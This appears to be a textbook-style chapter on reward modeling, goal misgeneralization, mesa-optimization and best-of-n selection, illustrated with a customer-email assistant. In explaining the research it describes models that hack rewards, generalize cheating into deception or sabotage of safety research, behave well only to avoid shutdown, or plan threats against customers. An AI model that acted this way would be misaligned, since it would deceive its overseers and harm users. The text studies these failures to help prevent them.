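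This can go wrong even with a small reward for progress. Suppose a dispute comes up about once every 100 emails. Asking the customer for details loses 1 point of goodwill, and settling the dispute in the next email earns 20. An assistant that does both averages about 0.19 points per email. Now suppose the policy forgets to ask, and the company encourages asking by changing its reward from −1 to +1. The assistant that asks and then settles disputes now averages about 0.21, but one that asks for more details in every email and never settles anything averages 1, even though it averages −1 by the true reward.

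The example follows a model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, in which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved that even slightly mixing means and ends can produce the worst possible policy when the goal is hard to reach again and the step before it is easy to repeat. People can unintentionally cause the same problem by preferring a clip for what it seems likely to lead to. Ibarz and colleagues' agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key because the learned reward model gave it reward for being there.

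Potential shaping avoids this problem. With the earlier bonus of 4 for "details requested", the policy earns 4 points for the first question and nothing for further questions, then loses the 4 points when it settles. But potential shaping needs a task with several steps, because for a single reply it only adds the same constant to every draft. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can speed up learning but can't compensate for a weakness that training doesn't remove.

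Compensating for such a weakness changes what the reward model rewards. If the assistant often gets dates wrong, the company might penalize every email that contains one. That is sensible for this assistant, but a later version that handles dates well would still avoid them, and someone examining the reward model couldn't tell whether the owner dislikes dates or an old assistant was bad at them. Leike and colleagues had argued that people who understand the reward function can tell what the agent is optimizing for and whether its aims match the user's. If the reward model is tailored to an assistant's weaknesses, they can no longer tell whether the aims match.

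The company can keep most of that clarity by storing the penalty for dates separately from the reward model. It would train the assistant on the sum of the two but measure regret and agreement with the owner using the original reward model alone. When it trains a new policy, it should try removing the penalty first.

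## Checking whether the policy has learned a different goal

A reward–result gap can also appear when training went well. Suppose that in every training email about a late order, the customer still wanted the order, so the best reply always offered a new delivery date. Now a customer writes that the cake was for a birthday last week and asks for a refund. The assistant books a new delivery for Thursday instead. The reward model correctly scores a refund higher, and the assistant is able to issue one. But it seems to have learned to arrange new dates rather than solve the customer's problem, because both goals led to the same replies in training.

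*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the 2018 idea part of a larger theory. It distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is what training selects for, which in reward modeling is the reward model's score. The behavioral objective is what the policy appears to optimize, a definition taken from Leike and colleagues.

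Only some systems have the third objective. A trained network might itself search through possible plans and pick the one that does best by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Training finds a network that performs well, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion that network happens to use, not one a programmer chose.

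| Gap | Name | In the late-order example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal and base objective | Outer alignment problem | The reward model scores a new date above a refund |
| Base objective and mesa-objective | Inner alignment problem | The reward model prefers the refund, but the assistant searches for replies that secure a new date |
| Base objective and behavioral objective | Reward–result gap | The reward model prefers the refund, but the assistant acts as if it wanted new dates, for whatever reason |

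Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of misaligned mesa-optimizers one kind of reward–result gap, because a wrong mesa-objective leads to wrong behavior. A gap can also exist without a mesa-objective, for example when a policy's training stalls.

Most of the causes that Leike and colleagues listed in 2018, such as rare rewards and too little exploration, involve a policy that failed to learn or that breaks down on strange inputs. The later concern is a policy that learned well but competently pursues a different goal. More training or better settings would fix many of the 2018 causes, but could make this kind of policy more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

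### Why training can select the wrong goal

Training scores a policy only on its behavior, so it can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior. If all the doors in a set of mazes are red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves formally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a fully capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

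Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect policies to learn a different goal fairly often. Many wrong goals fit the training data, along with only one right one, and some of the wrong ones will be simpler. A stand-in goal can also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing in twenty years, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it.

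A policy with the wrong goal can still behave well because it believes something false. For example, suppose a cleaning robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans very well until it learns where the dirt goes, so a more accurate picture of the world makes its behavior worse.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The team trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin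 and ran to the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated this at DeepMind and added other kinds of examples. The table shows several examples from both teams.

| Task | What coincided in training | What changed | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | The cheese moved | Went to the corner |
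| Reach a yellow line | The target was both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line appeared | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Keys were scarce, so collecting them all paid off | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected every key before opening the last chests |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful | Episodes ran for 200 steps instead of 25, often with no monsters left | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
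| Visit spheres in the right order | A partner always showed the right order | The partner went in the wrong order | Followed the partner and did worse than random movement |
| Work out sums with unknown values | Every example had two unknowns to ask about | The sum had none | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

The shield agent had enough information to learn the right goal, because it had earned points for apples and never for shields. But in 25-step episodes, always preferring shields worked nearly as well as preferring them only when monsters were present, so the wrong goal persisted. The agent with the misleading partner kept following that partner even though it could observe that it was losing points.

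The sums came from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples in its prompt and no reinforcement learning on the task. Useless keys can also distract language-model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's route. They suspect that the agent had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

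### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

An agent that misses the coin may just be bad at the game, so both teams needed ways to rule that out. Shah and colleagues do this in their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the policy could do the intended task in the new situation, or could quickly learn to with a little tuning, and that its behavior fits a different goal. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. The agent got past every obstacle when it followed the wrong partner, so a lack of skill doesn't explain that mistake.

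They also tested the CoinRun agent with an invisible coin. Its average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so it had been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. Without this baseline, occasional successes could look like a weak interest in coins.

It can be hard to tell what goal a policy has learned, even when the goal is clearly wrong. "Run right" and "run to the wall at the end" both explain the CoinRun agents' behavior. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and the agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different proxies for the coin.

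Langosco and colleagues also proposed a statistical test. It compares how well two explanations predict a route τ. In one, the route comes from an agent heading for some goal, with a few random moves. In the other, it comes from a "device" that follows a fixed rule, such as turning left whenever there is a wall ahead. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is

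P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / [p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)]

They tried the test on grid routes they had constructed to imitate each kind of failure. Routes to the goal's old location got a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, and mostly random wandering got about 7%. The test separated these cases cleanly, but it needs a list of all plausible goals, which nobody could write for an email assistant. The computation also quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

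### How much variation is enough

The CoinRun problem was surprisingly easy to reduce. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and more variation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins spread across only the last fifth of the level learned to seek the coin anywhere in it. Training the shield agent on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 solved its problem, because the longer episodes included situations without monsters.

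The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So 2% is not a general rule, and a developer has to measure how much variation a task needs.

Developers also have to know which features of the world to vary, and Shah and colleagues point out that many never change during training. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants instead of the intended goal, which was to arrange meetings the way its user likes. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

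Alternatively, the agent can keep learning in new situations without any reward there. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way on levels with moved coins generalized to the correct goal. This method still requires examples of the new situations, but they don't need to be labeled.

### Predicting which goal wins

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example so far with language models. It taught a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. As "Alice", the model answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time.

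The team then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model hadn't lost the skill, since it could answer the same question under the other label. The pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

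They explain this with a simple model in which training leaves each component policy unchanged and only shifts how often the model uses it. If policy i has share wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the overall average, gradient ascent changes the score that determines its share at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose the email assistant pursues the customer's interest in 20% of replies, arranges a new date in 40%, and writes something useless in 40%. On the training emails, the first two always earn 1 point and the last earns 0, so r̄ is 0.6. The rates are then

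customer's interest: 0.2 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

new dates: 0.4 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.16

useless replies: 0.4 · (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

The useless replies disappear, as they should. But the habit of arranging new dates also increases its lead over the intended policy, although the two earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in their model, whenever two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead. If real training works at all like this, a developer could learn something about the eventual goal by examining the model before reinforcement learning starts.

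That is a big assumption, because the researchers deliberately built these policies into the model. Still, they also built a model that is relevant to online feedback, whose behavior depended on the year in the prompt. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027. If an email company corrected such an assistant every month, each correction would fix only the previous month's behavior.

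### Misconduct that spreads from reward hacking

In the examples so far, the reward was right but the policy learned the wrong goal from it. A flawed reward can also teach a model more than the specific trick it reinforces. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in the kind of training used for released models, and found that the misconduct spread to other behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, place this among several findings that narrow misconduct can lead to harmful advice, deception or sabotage of safety research. A plausible explanation is that training strengthens a whole persona that the model already knows how to play, so a model rewarded for cheating on tests becomes more like someone who cheats.

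In one remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts to produce the bad behavior, then removes it after training. If the assistant is told to "write whatever gets the highest score, even if it isn't true", a false reply follows instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to make the assistant dishonest in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced the spread of misconduct by 75 to 90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions that bring out more of the bad behavior before training tend to leave less of it afterward, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without an expensive training run.

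Riché and colleagues list serious drawbacks of this remedy. It needs an instruction that produces the behavior, so it fails when the model refuses or lacks the ability. During reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to explore more bad strategies, and it can suppress good traits along with bad ones. The remedy also tends to make the bad trait conditional instead of removing it. Prompts that resemble the instruction can bring the trait back, including prompts with the opposite meaning.

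Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a small add-on network. They train the add-on to show the bad trait, attach it, unchanged, while the model learns the task, and then remove it. Because the add-on already supplies the bad behavior, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The method worked for traits that no instruction could produce, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. Its basic version also left fewer and weaker triggers. On average over nine test setups, the method offered better trade-offs between removing bad traits and keeping good ones, but the margins of error were too wide to say by how much. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the instruction but leaves it off training examples known to be clean, which show the model how to behave without it.

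Good behavior also seems to spread beyond the kinds of tasks used to train it. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that differed from the added conversations, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on a general misalignment test also rose, but that increase could be due to chance.

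These results don't show that the model acquired a single good goal. The team also compared many OpenAI models on a range of alignment tests, and the average correlation between tests was only about 0.1. Behavior also depends on model size and task design. In one environment from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), larger models mostly exploited users less while earning more reward, but a 4-billion-parameter model behaved well for half of its training and then became worse than the two smallest models.

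### Does a policy have a goal at all?

A network may be less orderly inside than the word "goal" suggests. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. They assume that a system that searches through plans will have a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The CoinRun agent, whose two parts valued different things, is evidence that a network can lack a single coherent goal. So is the Alice model, whose behavior is better described as a conditional habit than as any simple aim.

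Goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on the answer, though, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires only behavior that a goal describes well, not an internal representation of the goal. From the description "it runs right", we can predict what the CoinRun agent will do in a new level, which is enough to design a test. The skeptics do undermine the step from these experiments to mesa-optimizers, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate any.

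*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes a different assumption, that a capable agent will try to maximize its reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can was probably processing information about trash and cans at the time, so the reward makes it more concerned with trash and cans. Selecting for reward also selects equally for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximize and instead ask which habits a reward will build.

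The coin experiments support much of this view, since those agents did not maximize reward once the coin moved. The view also fits the experiment described earlier, in which models rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of trials. The reward–result gap still applies, because it concerns what a policy seems to optimize, whether or not that is reward.

The argument relies partly on an agent having no thoughts about reward early in training, so there are none to strengthen. It is weaker for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay acknowledges that it does not analyze pretraining. *Two notions of a goal* also distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success used in learning, two things the dispute tends to mix. Reward can be that measure without being something the agent acts to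 obtain.

Evidence from training can't easily show which goal a model has learned. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that training can favor the behavior of a model that seeks reward, one that follows a bundle of learned habits, or one that pursues some arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the same behavior in training can then lead to radically different results in use. In the worst case, which Shah and colleagues describe as hypothetical, a model with another goal behaves well because it has learned that people would otherwise shut it down. Ordinary behavioral tests would not expose such a model, and Shah and colleagues suggest examining its internal computations for signs that it represents its actions as unwanted.

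### When inner and outer failures blur

Shah and colleagues also give an example they can't classify. InstructGPT, trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. This would be an inner failure if training included few such questions and the model learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the tips, which would make it an outer failure. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels on such questions were inconsistent.

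If nobody gave feedback on a kind of question, there may be no fact about what the "correct" training signal was. Reward modeling has an advantage here because the reward model scores every answer. Langosco and colleagues observe that a policy exploiting a bad reward scores high on that reward, while a policy with the wrong goal scores low. So a developer can use the saved reward model to score the tips and a refusal, as in the earlier test with staff replies.

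One training run can produce both failures. A model that cheats on coding tests is doing what was rewarded. If it later sabotages safety research, which no reward covered, the problem is what it generalized from the cheating. Fixing the coding reward would help with both, but only in future models, because the current one has already learned from the flawed reward.

### A test for the email assistant

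The email company can adapt the coin experiments to find out whether its assistant wants to solve problems or arrange dates:

1. **List what coincided with high scores.** In the late-order emails, customers still wanted their orders and the best replies named a date. The staff should also note features that never varied, such as the language or the season.
2. **Separate the features.** Someone writes 100 late-order emails in which the customer asks for a refund. They should look like ordinary mail, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.
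3. **Check the reward model.** The owner and the reward model each compare a refund with a new date. If the reward model prefers the date, the company should repair it before blaming the policy.
4. **Measure the baseline.** The assistant answers each email twice, once as written and once with the refund request deleted. The second version plays the part of the invisible coin.
5. **Check the skill.** The assistant answers again with an explicit instruction from the owner to issue refunds.

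Suppose the policy issues 4 refunds on the original emails, 3 when the request is missing, and 96 when the owner tells it to issue them. It can issue refunds but is ignoring what the customer wants. If it issued only 10 even with the owner's instruction, it would probably need practice with refunds first.

To correct a wrong goal, the company could make 2% of the training emails refund requests, then raise the share until the behavior changes. These emails need no new labels because the reward model already scores the replies correctly. The company should keep other variations, such as customers who want a replacement or a different address, out of training and use them for the next test. An assistant that has learned only to issue refunds when someone mentions a birthday will fail that test.

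## Optimizing the reward model directly with best-of-n sampling, search and planning

Retraining the assistant on refund requests takes time, and the company has to notice the problem first. But the reward model already scores the refund higher, so the company can also use it while the assistant is answering. Suppose a customer's birthday cake came too late, and the assistant offers a refund in 4% of its draft replies. If it writes 64 drafts, there is a 93% chance that at least one offers a refund, and the reward model can select that one. The customer then gets the money back even though the policy is still more likely to offer a new delivery date.

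Using the reward model to select each output makes behavior depend less on what the policy learned in training. Stalled training or wrongly scaled rewards matter less, as long as the policy sometimes produces a good output. The planning that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 is a version of this idea. They did not list it as a remedy for the reward–result gap, although it seems to address the gap more directly than the three remedies they did list.

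### How best-of-n sampling works

Best-of-n sampling sends the highest-scoring of n independent drafts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how often each reply wins. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two replies have the same score, the method sends y with probability

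F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

because all n drafts have to score no higher than y, and at least one has to be y itself.

Suppose each of the assistant's drafts is one of three replies: an insult (10% of drafts), a vague promise (60%) or an honest refusal (30%). The reward model ranks the refusal highest and the insult lowest. Best-of-4 sends the refusal with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the vague promise with probability 24%, and the insult once in 10,000 times.

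The KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple upper bound. Sort all possible drafts by score, and let u be a draft's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the result is

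log n − (n − 1)/n

| Drafts per reply | Bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate over a single draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

The win rate of the best of n drafts against a fresh draft, measured by the reward model's own scores, can't exceed n/(n + 1), because the fresh draft has one chance in n + 1 of scoring highest.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the example with three replies, the actual divergence at n = 4 is 0.49 nats. If a policy has only two equally likely replies, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the policy rarely produces the same reply twice, as with long emails. For short stock replies, it overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the starting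 policy.

The disadvantage is the computing cost, because best-of-64 generates and scores 64 drafts for every email it sends. It can generate them in parallel, so the customer doesn't have to wait much longer, but the company still pays for all 64.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons and used them for best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning. For the largest model, people preferred answers chosen by best-of-64 68% of the time, and answers from reinforcement learning 58% of the time, over those of the same model trained only by imitation. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

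Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate afterward which visits were useful. Reinforcement learning requires careful tuning, and it makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been harder to exploit by sampling than by reinforcement learning.

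The comparison also gave best-of-64 far more compute per answer. When the team held compute per answer fixed, sampling was usually worthwhile, but only up to a point. They settled on 4 answers for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

Stiennon and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, human labelers judged their summaries about equally good. But the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy, so best-of-n achieves more reward for the same amount of divergence.

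This advantage is easy to overrate because the two methods use divergence differently. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. When *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares the methods at equal reward-model scores instead, reinforcement learning does worse at first but eventually reaches a higher peak in the gold score. Reinforcement learning can also easily move a policy 20 nats from its starting point, a divergence that best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion drafts per reply to reach.

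### Searching one sentence at a time

Best-of-n discards a lot of good text, because it rejects a draft with one bad sentence even if the rest is excellent. A search can instead choose each sentence before writing the next. But an ordinary reward model scores finished replies and can't reliably judge partial ones, so the search usually needs a value model, a network trained to predict the score that the finished reply will get.

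Suppose a good reply has four sentences, and the policy writes each one well a quarter of the time. Only one draft in 256 is then good throughout, and best-of-256 finds one 63% of the time. If the policy instead writes eight versions of each sentence and a perfect value model picks the best, it succeeds 66% of the time while generating only as much text as eight drafts. Real savings are smaller; Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

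The search takes less compute than best-of-256 but optimizes just as hard. The divergence bound applies to each sentence and adds up over the reply, so for the search it totals 4 · (log 8 − 7/8), or 4.8 nats, compared with 4.5 for best-of-256. A company that has measured how much optimization its reward model can take should therefore track divergence in nats rather than the number of drafts.

Tree search goes a step further by keeping several unfinished replies open and returning to earlier ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, repeats a cycle:

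1. Follow the branches that look best so far, with some preference for those it has rarely tried.
2. Add a new continuation.
3. Estimate the final score with the value model, or finish the reply and score it.
4. Update the estimates for every earlier choice on that branch.

DeepSeek-AI tried tree search for DeepSeek-R1 without success. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and a good value model was hard to train.

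The value model can also bring back the reward–result gap. It learns from replies that a particular policy completed, so its predictions reflect that policy's weaknesses. If the policy usually follows "I'm afraid we can't do that" with something rude, the value model learns that this opening leads to low scores. The search then abandons honest refusals after the first sentence, although the reward model would have scored a polite one highly.

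### Planning with a learned world model

The quality of an email often depends on what happens after the customer reads it. In the 2018 proposal, the agent therefore learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and uses it to plan. The email assistant would propose several replies, predict how the customer would react to each, and score the predicted outcomes with the reward model. It would then send the first email of the highest-scoring plan and plan again once the customer answered.

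Leike and colleagues expected several benefits. The assistant could predict the outcome of emailing everyone's salary to the company, see the low score, and not send the email. It could show the owner predicted outcomes and ask for feedback before acting. It could also adapt quickly when the reward model changed, because its next plan would use the new scores, while an ordinary policy would need more training.

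Planning could also remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. If the assistant scores predicted futures with its current reward model, it gains nothing by persuading its owner to like firm dates, because the owner's new preference wouldn't change those scores. But this doesn't prevent reward gaming. If the current reward model already overrates firm dates, the assistant will plan to promise them.

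Planning depends on a learned world model and a learned reward model, and a search can exploit errors in either. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that customers drop their complaints when the company threatens them. Plans involving threats will then look unusually successful among the thousands of possible plans. The assistant may send a threat even if the reward model correctly gives a dropped complaint a high score.

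The reward model also has to score situations the agent has never reached, where its scores are least reliable. In the small grids described earlier, planning with learned predictions reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, and predicting an angry customer's next three emails is much harder than predicting a move on a grid.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

A company can avoid paying for 64 drafts per email by training the policy to write the winning draft the first time. Lambert describes the simplest method, which developers call rejection sampling:

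1. Choose the prompts, for example by reusing those from earlier training.
2. Have the starting model write several responses to each.
3. Keep the responses that the reward model scores highest.
4. Train the starting model to imitate them.

Llama 2's developers trained on best-of-n outputs in this way. Lambert notes that the literature documents the details poorly, including how to choose the prompts and the reward model.

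*BOND* (2024) derives the probability that best-of-n would return each response and trains the policy to match that whole distribution. In the example with three replies, the target for n = 4 would be 76% refusals and 24% vague promises.

Developers can also repeat the process, as *Faster WIND* (2024) describes, using a gradually updated policy as the new starting point. If a policy imitated best-of-4 perfectly, taking the best of four of its drafts would equal best-of-16 from the original policy. Six rounds would equal best-of-4,096, or about 7.3 nats, even though each round used only four drafts. A developer who checks each round separately could easily overlook how much optimization has accumulated.

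Training a new policy to imitate best-of-n makes the results depend on training again. The policy may learn the tone of the winning responses but not the judgment behind them, and it may do badly on kinds of email that were missing from the prompts. It also learns the reward model's errors, so correcting the reward model no longer changes the assistant's behavior right away.

Alternatively, a developer can keep using best-of-n and train the policy to produce better sets of drafts, as Nakano and colleagues suggested. It may then be useful for the policy to try several different approaches, even if some are usually bad. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that each update then requires n samples from the current policy. To reduce this sampling, it trains a second policy to imitate best-of-n and samples from that instead.

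### When more drafts make the reply worse

Selection can't find a reply that the starting policy never writes. The refund was easy to find because it appeared in 4% of drafts. If it appeared in one draft in 1,000, the assistant would need 693 drafts for an even chance of getting it at least once. Drawing more drafts also raises the chance of selecting one that the reward model overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this trade-off with two numbers. Coverage, C, measures how much more likely the ideal policy makes its replies than the starting policy does. If a tenth of the starting policy's drafts are good and the ideal policy writes only those, C is 10. The other number, ε, is the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's drafts (the square root of the mean squared error). In this simple case, with rewards between 0 and 1,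 best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most about

e^(−n/C) + √n · ε

leaving out constants. The first term is roughly the chance that none of the n drafts is good. The second grows with n because the mean squared error of the selected draft can be up to n times the average.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total is 0.40 for 10 drafts, 0.08 for 50 and 0.32 for 1,000. These are upper limits on the shortfall, but Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the actual shortfall keeps growing with n.

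Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring draft is often the one the reward model overrated most, just as the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They call such hacking inevitable, but under the assumptions of their theorem, the true reward can rise steadily with n. It can also fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because it changes direction at most once, it has at most one peak.

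Developers find the value of n at which quality peaks by scoring a sample of drafts with both the reward model and a better judge. For example, a company could have people rate 500 drafts and then sort the drafts by reward-model score. If u is a draft's position in that order, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, best-of-n picks position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the ratings with these densities as weights estimates the quality for any n without sampling again.

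Suppose true quality equals u, except that the top 5% of drafts exploit an error and are worth 0. The average quality is then 0.45 for a single draft, 0.62 for best-of-4, 0.39 for best-of-16 and 0.04 for best-of-64. The estimate for best-of-64 depends almost entirely on the 25 highest-scoring drafts, so people should rate those with particular care. The procedure also gives a single n for all emails, although some kinds may tolerate much more selection than others.

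### More cautious selection

Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also tested, picks a draft at random instead of always choosing the one with the highest score. Each draft's probability is proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. If three drafts score 2.0, 1.5 and 0, a λ of 1 gives them probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. At λ = 5, the first draft's probability rises to 92%. In tests with small reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning either λ or n avoided the fall in true reward. Where a reward model was consistently wrong, the best λ was zero, which amounts to ignoring its scores.

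Huang and colleagues limit how much more likely any draft can become. They give each draft the weight

w = max(0, (r − t) / β)

where β sets the amount of caution and the software chooses the threshold t so that the weights average 1. A draft's chance of selection is then proportional to its weight. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, no weight can exceed 6.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 is gibberish that the reward model gives a perfect score. Best-of-10,000 would send gibberish 63% of the time, while the cautious rule would send it at most 6 times in 10,000, however many drafts the assistant writes. The same limit applies to good replies, so a refund that appears in 4% of drafts could appear in at most 24% of the replies sent. Lowering β to 0.02 would let the refund reach 100%, but also let gibberish rise to about 50 in 10,000.

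In the experiments, the reward model mattered more than the selection rule. On grade-school math, with the weakest reward model and 8,192 samples, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the rules were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the cautious rule because the team tuned β but not n.

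Yu and colleagues object that this rule treats all unusual drafts alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They calculate their own penalty, described earlier, separately for each draft. On grade-school math, it raised the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples from 79.3% to 82.6%.

The reward model itself can also be trained to score responses conservatively. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning of the reward model raised the win rate against human-written text from 28% to 38% with 16 samples, but only from 34% to 37% with 128.

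### When to sample, search or train

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method to try, since it requires no further training and its main setting is n. It works well if good drafts are fairly common and the reward model ranks them correctly. The company can double n whenever it doubles its comparisons, according to the rule from Aouad and colleagues.

Searching one step at a time makes more sense for long outputs when good steps are common but good complete outputs are rare, provided there is a way to judge partial outputs. Planning is worth its extra complexity when an output's consequences matter more than its wording and the company can check the predicted consequences against what happened.

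Training is better than sampling for rare skills and large volumes. Reinforcement learning can build on an occasional success until it becomes common, whereas sampling has to produce it again for every email. If a draft costs a tenth of a cent, best-of-64 adds 6.3 cents to each email. A $3,000 training run that achieved the same quality would pay for itself after about 48,000 emails.

### Testing for unclaimed reward

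A company that prefers training can still use best-of-n to test whether its trained policy could earn more reward. It could take 200 emails, have the starting policy write 64 drafts for each, and keep the draft the reward model scores highest. The trained policy would write one reply to each email. If the selected drafts score higher on average than these replies, the difference is a lower bound on the trained policy's regret under the reward model.

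A comparison between the trained policy and best-of-n should subtract any KL penalty from both scores. For example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a trained policy that averages 5.0 points at a KL divergence of 12 nats is left with 3.8. Best-of-64 that averages 5.6 points at no more than 3.17 nats is left with about 5.3. The trained policy therefore falls at least about 1.5 points short of what was achievable on its own training objective.

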